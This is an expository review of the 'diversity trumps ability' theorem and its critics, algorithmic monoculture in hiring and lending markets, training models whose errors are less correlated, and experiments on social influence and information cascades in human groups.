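Hong and Page consider groups formed by independent random draws from a pool of solvers, where every solver has some chance of selection at each draw and can be drawn more than once. They prove that there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms the best N₁ out of N randomly drawn solvers.

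An example with two agents shows why. Suppose solutions A, B, C and D are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ruth finds D if she starts from A or B, but gets stuck at C. Sam finds D if he starts from C, but gets stuck at A and B. Over the four starting points, Ruth averages 3.75 and Sam averages 2.75. Together they always reach D, so they average 4. Two copies of Ruth still average 3.75, because the second gets stuck where the first did.

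The proof first shows that a large random group almost always finds the best solution. Let m be the chance of drawing the solver that is least likely to come up. At any solution except the best, some solver can move on, so a single draw produces a solver who is stuck there with probability at most 1 − m. All N₁ draws do so with probability at most (1 − m) to the power N₁. If there are S solutions in all, the chance that the group is stuck anywhere short of the best is at most

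(S − 1)(1 − m)^N₁

This approaches zero as N₁ grows. If Ruth and Sam are equally likely to be drawn, ten draws reduce it to 3 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

The next step of the proof is to let N grow while N₁ stays fixed. By the law of large numbers, the top solver makes up a steady share of the N draws, so eventually there are more than N₁ copies of it, enough to fill the selected group. For example, the best ten of a thousand draws from Ruth and Sam will almost certainly all be Ruth. Ten Ruths do no better than one, and one Ruth sometimes fails, so the random group wins.

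Hong and Page acknowledge that the identical copies are an artifact of assuming a finite set of solutions. In their more general version, the best solvers become similar but need not be identical.

### Thompson's objections

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem can fail when two solutions have equal value, because one solver may move from the first to the second while another moves back, and both satisfy the diversity condition without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the proof.

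Thompson's charge of triviality is harder to dismiss. The conditions guarantee that the whole pool working together always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails, from which it follows almost immediately that the whole pool beats any number of copies of the best solver. Thompson illustrates the random draws with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be the top solver. But an employer with six applicants can't pick fifty of them, so she concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* also treats the use of copies as an assumption unrelated to diversity or ability, and proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem under conditions meant to make the comparison fair.

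Thompson is right about the employer, but the clones are less far-fetched for AI. A company that tests several language models, picks the top scorer and runs fifty copies has built something close to the theorem's losing group. Thompson observes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, but a program that manages AI agents can send each copy to a different wall. Dividing the work this way avoids duplication but doesn't remove a weakness that every copy shares.

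She also showed that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation, so the simulation's results have to be judged separately. If the highest point on the circle is farther from the second-highest than the longest step, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest, which violates the diversity condition. With 2,000 points and steps of up to 20, this happens on about 99% of circles.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its cause. If diversity made the random groups better, groups chosen for maximum diversity should do better still, but the ones she built did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She said that Hong and Page's measure of difference could just as well be called hostility, and concluded that the simulation illustrates the known power of randomness in algorithms.

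### The replies

The strongest answer concerns how Hong and Page measured diversity. Their formula counts the rules (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different because no position matches, although both use the same three step lengths. The ten rules (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on to (10, 1, 2) would get a perfect diversity score with only ten step lengths among them, while ten random rules with steps of up to 20 would use about 16 on average. A group can therefore get a perfect score and still have fewer step lengths to try when it is stuck than a random group would.

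Thompson's own example fits this explanation. In the two groups she printed, the ten best solvers together used 10 of the 20 available step lengths, while the ten random solvers used 19. The groups differ little on Hong and Page's measure, with totals of 120 and 131 out of a possible 135.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested whether randomness explains the advantage by building groups that covered as many step lengths as possible. These groups significantly outperformed random ones, so randomness can't be the cause. According to Grim and colleagues, Singer also found in a separate 2019 paper that groups that are diverse by some measures are stronger than random groups.

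They also report that Page had already added an assumption to the theorem in 2007 to deal with ties, and that Kuehn argued in 2017 that the rest of Thompson's critique does little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. Kuehn's point holds for modest uses, such as the claim that diversity can sometimes outweigh ability, but not for Page's advice, which Thompson quotes, that an employer choosing two hundred people from thousands should keep the theorem in mind.

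### When the best solvers win

Grim and colleagues accept the original simulation result. On 1,000 random circles, their groups of nine random solvers averaged 94.82 and the nine best averaged 92.53, and the random group scored higher 97.6 per cent of the time. But they dispute that the best solvers had any real ability. Real ability should carry over to new problems, as an expert on livestock should be able to judge the next herd as well. When every value is random, nothing about one circle carries over to the next, so the top solvers were just lucky.

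They therefore made the circles smoother. For a smoothing factor of 5, for example, they set random heights at points about 5 steps apart on average and joined them with straight lines, which creates slopes that a solver can climb. Solvers that did well on one smoothed circle now tended to do well on another. In a longer preprint, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, they report that solvers' scores on two fully random circles had a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.89 at a smoothing factor of 1 and 0.98 at 4. The same kinds of rule kept performing best, typically with a step of 1 for climbing a slope and, on the smoother circles, a step of 12 for jumping a valley.

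With steps of up to 12, the random groups did better until the smoothing factor reached about 4, and beyond that the groups of the best solvers won by a small margin. At a factor of 6, the best group averaged 0.760 and the random group 0.756.

At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups regained their lead once the rules could include steps of up to 24. As a rough guide, they led whenever the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. Random groups also did better than groups of the best solvers when the groups were larger, but worse when they were smaller.

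How a group worked together also mattered, although Hong and Page had reported that their findings didn't seem to depend on it. Grim and colleagues found a large difference between the relay and a tournament, in which all members search from the same point at once and then restart from the best solution any of them found. Tournaments strongly favored random groups. In the preprint's nine-member tournaments, every mixture of top performers and random solvers beat both pure groups, and groups with three or four top performers did best.

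A tournament gains little from a second solver with the same habits, because both start from the same place and search in the same directions. Asking several AI agents the same question at the same time is similar. But the tournament's solvers are simulated search rules, and the best proportion for them can't be used to decide how many different language models a company should use.

### What a diverse group needs

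The claim that "diversity trumps ability" does not hold in general. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, still defends the theorem against critics who dismiss it as irrelevant to real democracies.

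The narrower claim still holds. A varied group can beat a group of individually better performers if the better performers fail in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* separates two conditions for this: the diverse solvers must explore more possibilities, and the experts must resemble one another. If the top performers already fail in different places, there is no reason to replace them with weaker ones.

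A diverse group therefore needs competent members who err or get stuck in different places, and a way to combine what they find. How competent the members must be depends on how the group combines their answers. In Hong and Page's relay, a useless solver does no harm because the group accepts only improvements, but when a group averages or votes, every bad answer counts toward the result.

The relay also requires every solver to see the true value of each solution it considers, which solvers in real groups often can't do. Suppose two coding agents can each fix 60 bugs out of 100. If they fix the same 60, the second adds nothing. If each fixes all the bugs the other misses, they overlap on 20 and can fix all 100 between them, provided reliable tests show which repair works. Without tests, someone has to choose between a right and a wrong repair for 80 of the bugs. Tossing a coin would get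 40 of those right on average, for a total of 60, the same as one agent working alone.

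## Theory of markets in which every firm uses the same algorithm

Firms that compete for staff each rank the applicants and hire separately, rather than pooling their judgments as a team does. But who gets hired across the market depends on all the firms' judgments, so errors they share can lower the overall quality of hiring.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can end up with worse staff because they all use the same hiring algorithm, even when that algorithm is better than any firm's own method. This can happen in their model even though conditions never change. Earlier concerns about algorithmic monoculture assumed that a more accurate shared algorithm would improve decisions in ordinary times but risk widespread failure when conditions changed.

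### Two firms and three candidates

Two firms each want to hire one person. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but the firms have only noisy rankings of the candidates. A firm can get its ranking from its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other recruiter's, or from an algorithm that would give both firms the same ranking. The recruiters are equally accurate, and the algorithm is somewhat more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate in its own.

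In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, a ranking with d pairs of candidates in the wrong order is φᵈ times less likely than the true ranking, so a larger φ means greater accuracy. Suppose, for example, that Ines is worth 100 to a firm, Joel 50 and Kim 0, and that φ is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm. A recruiter then ranks Ines first 57.1 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 59.5 per cent. The average value of a firm's hire depends on both firms' choices.

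| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and average 61.7, although they would have averaged 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters. Ines, the best candidate, ends up without a job 12.9 per cent of the time when both use the algorithm and 11.6 per cent when both use recruiters.

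The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm, because its average hire is worth 73.3 instead of 71.4. But the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 50.0 on average. If both firms had used recruiters, the second hire would have been worth 52.7, because the second recruiter would have judged the remaining candidates independently. A recruiter at the second firm may spot Ines after the first firm has overlooked her, but an algorithm that wrongly ranks her last does so for both firms. The second firm loses 2.7 on average, more than the 1.9 the first firm gains.

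A firm doesn't gain overall by going back to its recruiter while its rival keeps the algorithm. The switch raises the value of its hire from 50.0 to 51.6 when it hires second, but lowers it from 73.3 to 71.4 when it hires first. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

### When the theorem holds

Their general theorem has two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. This is equivalent to the firm hiring second preferring an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left.

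Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt to their joint loss. Suppose a vendor starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because the two are equally accurate and independence helps. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm, so at some point in between it is indifferent. At that point, the firm does equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. But a firm with a recruiter does worse against a rival with the algorithm than against a rival with a recruiter, so both firms would do better if both used recruiters. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm strictly prefers it when its rival uses it, even though both would still do better with recruiters.

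In the example, the firms fall into this trap only if the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival has the algorithm keeps its recruiter, and above it the algorithm is accurate enough to leave both firms better off.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. With three candidates, they also hold when each candidate's score is the true value plus noise from a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails. But they can fail in other cases. With 15 candidates and Laplace noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. With Gumbel noise, another common type, the second firm does equally well with either ranking.

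The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are modest. In an example with three candidates and normal noise, hires made with the shared algorithm are worth about 4 per cent less than hires made with recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could go unnoticed, because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

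### Many firms and many applicants

The benefit of independent evaluations can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market with fewer jobs than applicants, in which all firms want the best applicants and applicants have preferences among firms. They assume the market reaches a stable matching, meaning that no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they ended up with. If the firms are equally large and applicants' preferences are random, every firm sets the same minimum score. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above it, and applicants take the offer they like best.

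Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score for an applicant. Under polyculture, each firm has its own score, equal to the applicant's true value plus independent noise, and the applicant gets a job if the highest of these scores is above the hiring cutoff.

One of the simulated markets is simple enough to work out by hand. Applicants' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. Under monoculture, an applicant needs a score (true value plus noise) above 0.5 to be hired, so their chance of a job equals their true value. An applicant with a true value of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance, however many firms there are. The average true value of those hired is 0.67, compared with 0.75 if firms knew everyone's true value.

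Under polyculture with many firms, almost every applicant will have at least one firm that overrates them by nearly the maximum of 0.5. The highest score of someone worth 0.8 is then close to 1.3, and of someone worth 0.2, close to 0.7. The score needed to get a job rises to about 1, so almost everyone in the better half of applicants gets a job and almost nobody else does. The market sorts applicants almost perfectly even though no firm shares its information. With enough firms, polyculture beats monoculture even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any single firm's method.

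This works only if extreme overestimates are rare enough. Averaging many independent scores would reveal the better applicant whenever the noise has a finite mean, but this market selects applicants by their highest score. With light-tailed noise, such as normal noise, the highest of many scores is predictable, so differences between applicants' highest scores reflect differences in true value. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that with long-tailed noise, where huge overestimates are fairly common, the highest score depends almost entirely on luck. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a job then approaches the same value. The people hired in the example would be worth only 0.5 on average, no better than a random draw. With exponential noise, which lies between these cases, their simulations showed little change as firms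 were added.

Applicants may see monoculture differently from firms. Anyone acceptable to one firm is acceptable to all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favorite firm. Under polyculture, a successful applicant may have only one offer, from a firm far down their list. The applicant worth 0.8 therefore has to weigh an 80 per cent chance of a job at their favorite firm under monoculture against near certainty of some job under polyculture. The guarantee of a first choice depends on applicants wanting different firms, but in simulations where their preferences overlapped, people hired under monoculture still got firms they ranked higher, on average, than people hired under polyculture did.

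Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely, because every application gets the same score, whereas under polyculture each one is a new chance. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions data showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. If some people can submit more applications than others, polyculture favors them and becomes less accurate, because weaker applicants who apply widely displace stronger ones who submit few applications.

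### Applicants whom every firm rejects

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that monoculture threatens to systemically exclude people from opportunities such as employment. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman object to this even when the people excluded don't belong to any recognizable social group, and they propose making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

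Creel later based the argument on contractualism, the view that a social arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. In her view, people excluded everywhere could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to other people.

Peng and Garg's market illustrates Hedden and Raghavan's reply that a fixed number of jobs leaves a fixed number of people without one. Half the applicants go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because the hiring threshold under monoculture falls just enough to fill the vacancies.

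Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either monoculture or polyculture can be more likely to exclude a whole social group, depending on the algorithms' biases. Suppose there are 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. Under monoculture, one biased algorithm could shut out a group of ten by ranking its members last. Under polyculture, they point out, people can miss out without ranking last anywhere. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favorite and hires that person. Bias may be easier to detect under monoculture, because there is only one ranking to inspect.

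They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people unemployed year after year. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms still hire A and C, and B is unemployed both years. If the firms had shared a ranking, the candidate ranked last would have gone without a job, and that could have been a different person each year.

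The reply fails when the number of opportunities isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hires everyone who scores above a cutoff that doesn't depend on what other firms do, more people get jobs under polyculture. They give film awards as another example, since every jury can honor the same actor.

Lending is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan treat it as similar to hiring, because lenders have roughly a certain amount to lend and a borrower can take on only so much debt. This is reasonable for a lender that runs out of money before it runs out of good applicants, but not for one that approves everyone above a set credit score and raises more money when more people qualify. When lenders work the second way, a creditworthy applicant whom one wrongly refuses can get a loan from another without taking it from anyone else, so shared errors do increase the number of people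 shut out.

But independent errors also give applicants who won't repay more chances to get a loan. If ten lenders each wrongly approve 10 per cent of these applicants, and their errors are independent, an applicant who tries all ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one loan. If the lenders all use the same algorithm, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

### Whether firms should use lotteries

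As an alternative to monoculture, Creel prefers that individual firms randomize. Suppose ten firms screen résumés with the same algorithm and a candidate scores just below the cutoff. If each firm independently gives such candidates a 20 per cent chance of reaching a human reader, the candidate has an 89 per cent chance of reaching at least one. Differences in score near the cutoff are often smaller than the algorithm's errors, so a lottery there reduces accuracy only slightly.

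Jain, Creel and Wilson also defended randomization on grounds of fairness in 2024, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory of how to distribute a good that can't be divided. Broome holds that people with equal claims should have equal chances, and that people with unequal claims should usually have chances in proportion to those claims. On this view, a slightly less qualified candidate should have a slightly smaller chance rather than no chance.

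Hedden and Raghavan reply that Broome gives no argument for extending lotteries to unequal claims, and that fairness may instead require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a system that gives more people a chance isn't always closer to the ideal. If two candidates should have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the stronger one is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

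They also question Creel's view that a candidate has had a chance only if a person considers the application. A sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that passing the screening can have some value in itself, such as interview practice, but when jobs are limited, a lottery can help one candidate get a job only at another's expense.

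Lotteries also can't reproduce the accuracy of Peng and Garg's polyculture, in which each firm has separate evidence about the applicant's true value. Firms that add random numbers to a shared score will rank applicants differently, but if the algorithm has undervalued someone, every firm still starts from the same low score.

### One algorithm built from many

Hedden and Raghavan argue that firms can share an algorithm without losing the information in their separate judgments. The shared algorithm could be an ensemble that combines the scores the firms would have produced separately. It could match a polyculture by simulating it, and it can do better by combining the scores more efficiently. In Peng and Garg's market, an applicant's outcome depends on their highest score, which discards most of the evidence. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed, the average score is a better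 guide to the applicant's quality.

They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. Each score was the candidate's true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, the firms shared one score for each candidate. In polyculture, each firm had its own score, and in ensemble monoculture, all firms used the average of those separate scores. With ten firms, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to about 0.16.

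Whether firms hired one after another or all at once, the ensemble chose the best candidates, polyculture came a close second, and ordinary monoculture was further behind. So ordinary monoculture does worse in these simulations because it has only one noisy score per candidate. Sharing a ranking doesn't lower the average quality of hires if the ranking includes every firm's evidence.

A central vendor would have difficulty gathering all the evidence that separate firms use. One firm may give a personality test while another looks at social media, and the vendor would have to do both for every candidate, perhaps for little gain. To build an ensemble from the judgments of hiring managers, it would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of automating the work. An ensemble of language models is easier to assemble, but averaging their judgments removes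 only the errors they don't share.

### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that it can keep firms from learning about candidates. A firm finds out how good a certain kind of candidate is by hiring one. If every firm relies on an algorithm that undervalues such candidates, no firm hires them, so the mistake goes undiscovered.

Hedden and Raghavan compare monoculture and polyculture using a bandit problem, in which people arrive one at a time and choose between two options whose success rates they don't know. Each person picks the option with the better record so far in the results they can see. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a small initial sample shared with everyone.

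Suppose option A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and option B 50 per cent. If A has an unlucky early run and its record drops to 40 per cent, people switch to B. B's record then stays near 50 per cent, so nobody returns to A and its misleading record never improves. Under monoculture, one such run can mislead everyone, but under polyculture, other groups may continue to use A and show that it is better. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 choices, the groups' combined records identified the better option more often when there were more groups. They also prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to misidentify the better option.

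Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms can't hire the same person and most must go further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm could see how all the hires had performed. Polyculture still chose better workers than ordinary monoculture and led to fewer mistakes about which workers were best. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information chose better workers than either and identified the best about as well as polyculture did.

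A shared algorithm could also explore deliberately, for example by raising the scores of candidates whose quality is uncertain. But a recruiter who wants the best available person today has little reason to hire an uncertain candidate so that other recruiters can learn from the result. Hedden and Raghavan think this problem is often manageable, since large platforms already experiment and even a little randomness or variety among users can provide enough exploration. The value of exploration gives firms a reason to use lotteries apart from fairness, because some of the people hired by chance will turn out to be better than their scores indicated.

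### How much firms can lose when they choose freely

Peng and Garg compare a market where every firm must share an algorithm with one where none does. If firms can choose, some may look for information their rivals lack, which limits the damage. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, calculate the limit in a general version of the two-firm model. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.)

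The price of anarchy is the total value of the hires under the best possible combination of choices, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this ratio is never more than 2, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. Even in the worst equilibrium, the firms therefore achieve at least half of the best total possible with the rankings available to them.

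The proof divides the people hired under the best combination of rankings into those whom an earlier firm has already hired in the equilibrium and those still available when their firm's turn comes. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total must also be at least half of the best total, because it includes those people. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best combination and, on average, hire someone at least as good as its available candidate. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms' hires must already be worth at least as much, on average, as those candidates.

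The bound assumes that each firm hires one person, the firms hire in random order, they agree on what each candidate is worth, and no candidate has a negative value. It also assumes that different ranking methods err independently. The most important assumption is stochastic consistency, which means that if we fix everyone else's position in a ranking, the better of the two remaining candidates is at least as likely to rank above the other as below. The Mallows model meets this condition, as do rankings with independent normal or Laplace noise.

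Real rankings may violate this condition if they are biased against certain candidates. If the correct order is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². This is 2 when δ is 0, about 2.6 when δ is 0.2, and 5 when δ is 0.5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. But a factor of 2 can be a very weak guarantee. In the market where values ran evenly from 0 to 1 and half the applicants got jobs, perfect hiring gave an average of 0.75 and random hiring gave 0.5. That is a ratio of 1.5, so even random hiring would satisfy the bound. The bound also depends on the assumption that no worker has negative value. If some workers cost more than they produce, Kleinberg and Raghavan can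 construct cases in which the best arrangement yields a profit and the shared algorithm yields a loss.

A similar limit applies when people search instead of hire. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), N searchers with the same beliefs each open one box, and those who find the prize split it equally. Suppose one box has a 50 per cent chance of containing the prize and N others each have a chance of 1/(2N). If all the searchers open the likely box, each expects 1/(2N) of the prize and would gain nothing by moving to another. They then find the prize half the time, whereas ten searchers opening ten different boxes, including the likely one, would find it 95 per cent of the time. The ratio of 1.9 matches the general bound of 2 − 1/N, so in this game a group that shares a correct belief can miss nearly half the discoveries it could have made.

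### Training models that don't fail together

If independent errors are valuable, a vendor might try to produce them by training several models on the data it already has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines when this can work for yes-or-no decisions, measuring the chance that all k models are wrong about the same person. If each of five models had its own independent training data and a 10 per cent chance of misjudging that person, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. That rate is the benchmark for five models trained on one data set.

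Whether training more models helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to a group with an unusual career history, and the data set contains 1,000 randomly chosen records of qualified applicants. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is from this group. If so, the models may all reject its members, and training more models on the same records doesn't help. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of a joint failure to γ.

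Other errors come from random choices made during training, and using several models can help with these. A training method is replicable if, with the same random choices, it usually gives the same answer even on a different sample of data from the same source. Since changing the data rarely changes the answer, the method's mistakes must depend mainly on the random choices. Training again on the same data with new random choices therefore gives another chance of being right.

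The theorem needs only a weaker form of replicability, which concerns the answer about one person at a time. Let q be the chance that one trained model misjudges the person, with q below one half, and let r be the largest chance that changing the data changes the answer. Then the chance that all k models misjudge the person is at most (2q + √r)ᵏ for at least a fraction 1 − √r of possible data sets. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.01, five models all fail at most 0.24 per cent of the time on at least 90 per cent of data sets. This bound is much lower than one model's failure rate of 10 per cent, but higher than the rate for five models trained on independent data sets.

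However, replicable training needs a lot of data, so a vendor with enough records to train each model on a separate set will usually do better that way. Splitting the data can help even when the total amount is fixed. When some rule of the kind being learned fits the data perfectly, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against failing together than two copies of one model trained on everything. But each model then learns from less data, so a firm that cares only about its own accuracy would prefer the model trained on all of it.

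## Experiments with people and with separately written software

People are the obvious comparison for AI agents, and their errors aren't independent either. Experiments with crowds show what happens when people see each other's answers, while software experiments have found that programmers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes.

### What seeing other guesses does to a crowd

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Payment depended only on how close each answer was to the truth, so nobody earned anything by agreeing with the others.

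For two of the questions, the students saw the average of their group's previous answers before each new attempt. For another two they saw everyone's answers, and for the remaining two, the control condition, they saw neither. The questions in each condition varied from group to group.

A few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary mean. The true number of registered assaults was 9,272, the median guess was 4,000 and the mean guess was 135,051. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives huge numbers less weight by averaging the logarithms of the guesses. On the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess 77.1 per cent of the time. The ordinary mean was closer only 21.3 per cent of the time.

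Seeing other answers made the students' guesses much more alike without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. In the control condition, neither the spread of the guesses nor the group's error changed much. The students who saw other answers must still have become more accurate on average. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the group's squared error stays the same while the variance of the guesses falls, the average squared error of the members falls by the same amount.

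Seeing other answers also made a group's guesses a worse guide to where the truth lay. Lorenz and colleagues scored each group's twelve guesses by counting those at or below the truth and those at or above it, and taking the smaller number. The score is 6 when the truth is in the middle of the guesses and 0 when every guess is too high or every guess is too low. It was about one point lower when students saw other answers. Yet these students gained more confidence between their first and last guesses than students in the control condition did.

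The word "undermine" fits these changes in range and confidence better than the effect on accuracy, because the group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, for which the geometric mean was always too low and the ordinary mean was usually much too high. Showing students the ordinary mean therefore pulled their guesses up toward the truth. They also found less damage on easier questions.

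### When influence improves the average

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reported that influence can make a crowd more accurate. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, in which everyone has about the same influence; a centralized network, in which one person at the hub influences everyone else; or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. The group's estimates improved in decentralized networks and got worse in centralized ones.

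Becker and colleagues' explanation is that people with accurate guesses tend to revise them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 60, 70, 90 and 100, for an average of 80. If everyone moves halfway toward 80, the average stays at 80. But if the two best guessers keep their guesses and the others move halfway, the guesses become 70, 75, 90 and 100, and the average rises to about 84.

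In a centralized network, the result depends heavily on who is at the hub. If the person who guessed 60 is at the hub and keeps that guess, and the others move halfway toward it, the average falls to 70. If the person who guessed 100 is at the hub instead, the average rises to 90.

Network shape doesn't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found so little improvement, because their students all had equal influence too. But the two results are compatible. Lorenz and colleagues had 24 group results in each condition, too few to rule out a modest improvement, and the small fall in error they saw was in the direction Becker and colleagues later reported.

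*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network also depends on the distribution of people's starting guesses. On the assault question, for example, a typical student who guessed 4,000 was far closer to the truth than the ordinary mean of 135,051, so putting that student at the hub would have improved the mean. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduces an earlier experiment with a mathematical model, similarly concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether influence helps or harms without knowing the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

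Influence can therefore make an average more accurate while making the errors in individual estimates less independent. The closer agreement that results is not further evidence that the average is right.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether information cascades form among real people. A die throw selected one of two urns. One contained two light marbles and one dark, and the other contained two dark and one light. Each participant in turn saw one marble drawn from the chosen urn and publicly guessed which urn it was. The marble went back into the urn before the next draw. Later participants heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the marbles drawn earlier. A correct guess earned $2.

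After two matching guesses, a third participant should make the same guess even if their own marble favors the other urn. In the version with these two urns, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where earlier guesses made one possible.

Some cascades settle on the wrong urn. Two misleading marbles in a row have a probability of 1/9 and two accurate ones have a probability of 4/9, so one cascade in five should be wrong if people follow their own marble whenever the evidence is tied. People who refuse to join a cascade make wrong cascades less damaging for everyone after them, because their guesses reveal new evidence.

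Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and varied what participants were paid for. They again saw substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming with others, as some real institutions do. Paying people when the majority is right gives them a reason to reveal which marble they drew, since the group can then use that information.

### How correlated human errors are

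The correlation between people's errors, ρ, has no standard value. It depends on the size of the errors judges share relative to those private to each judge, and both vary with the task.

The Zurich results allow a rough estimate for students who had not yet seen any other answers. If the logarithms of their guesses followed a normal distribution, a crowd average that beats an individual 77.1 per cent of the time must have an error about 0.3 times the standard deviation of the guesses. Treating this common error as correlation gives

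ρ ≈ 0.3²/(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.08

At that level of correlation, 144 students are equivalent to about 11 independent judges. The estimate is crude because it treats the six questions as alike. The correlation is low mainly because the private errors were huge. The shared errors were also large, and the geometric mean was more than 50 per cent too low on two of the six questions.

Professional forecasters can be far more accurate than these students and still have more highly correlated errors. Suppose economists forecast next year's inflation, and unforeseeable events typically move it by 1.5 percentage points. Each economist also makes a private error, typically of 0.5 points. The events shift every forecast's error by the same amount, so the correlation between two economists' errors is 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.5²) = 0.9. Halving the private errors would make each economist more accurate but raise the correlation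 to 0.97.

Another way to measure shared error is to count how often two judges bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low. If errors are normally distributed and average zero, a pair brackets it 50 per cent of the time when ρ is 0, about 40 per cent when ρ is 0.3, and 14 per cent when ρ is 0.9. When both judges err in the same direction, averaging their answers gives an error no smaller than the average of their two errors.

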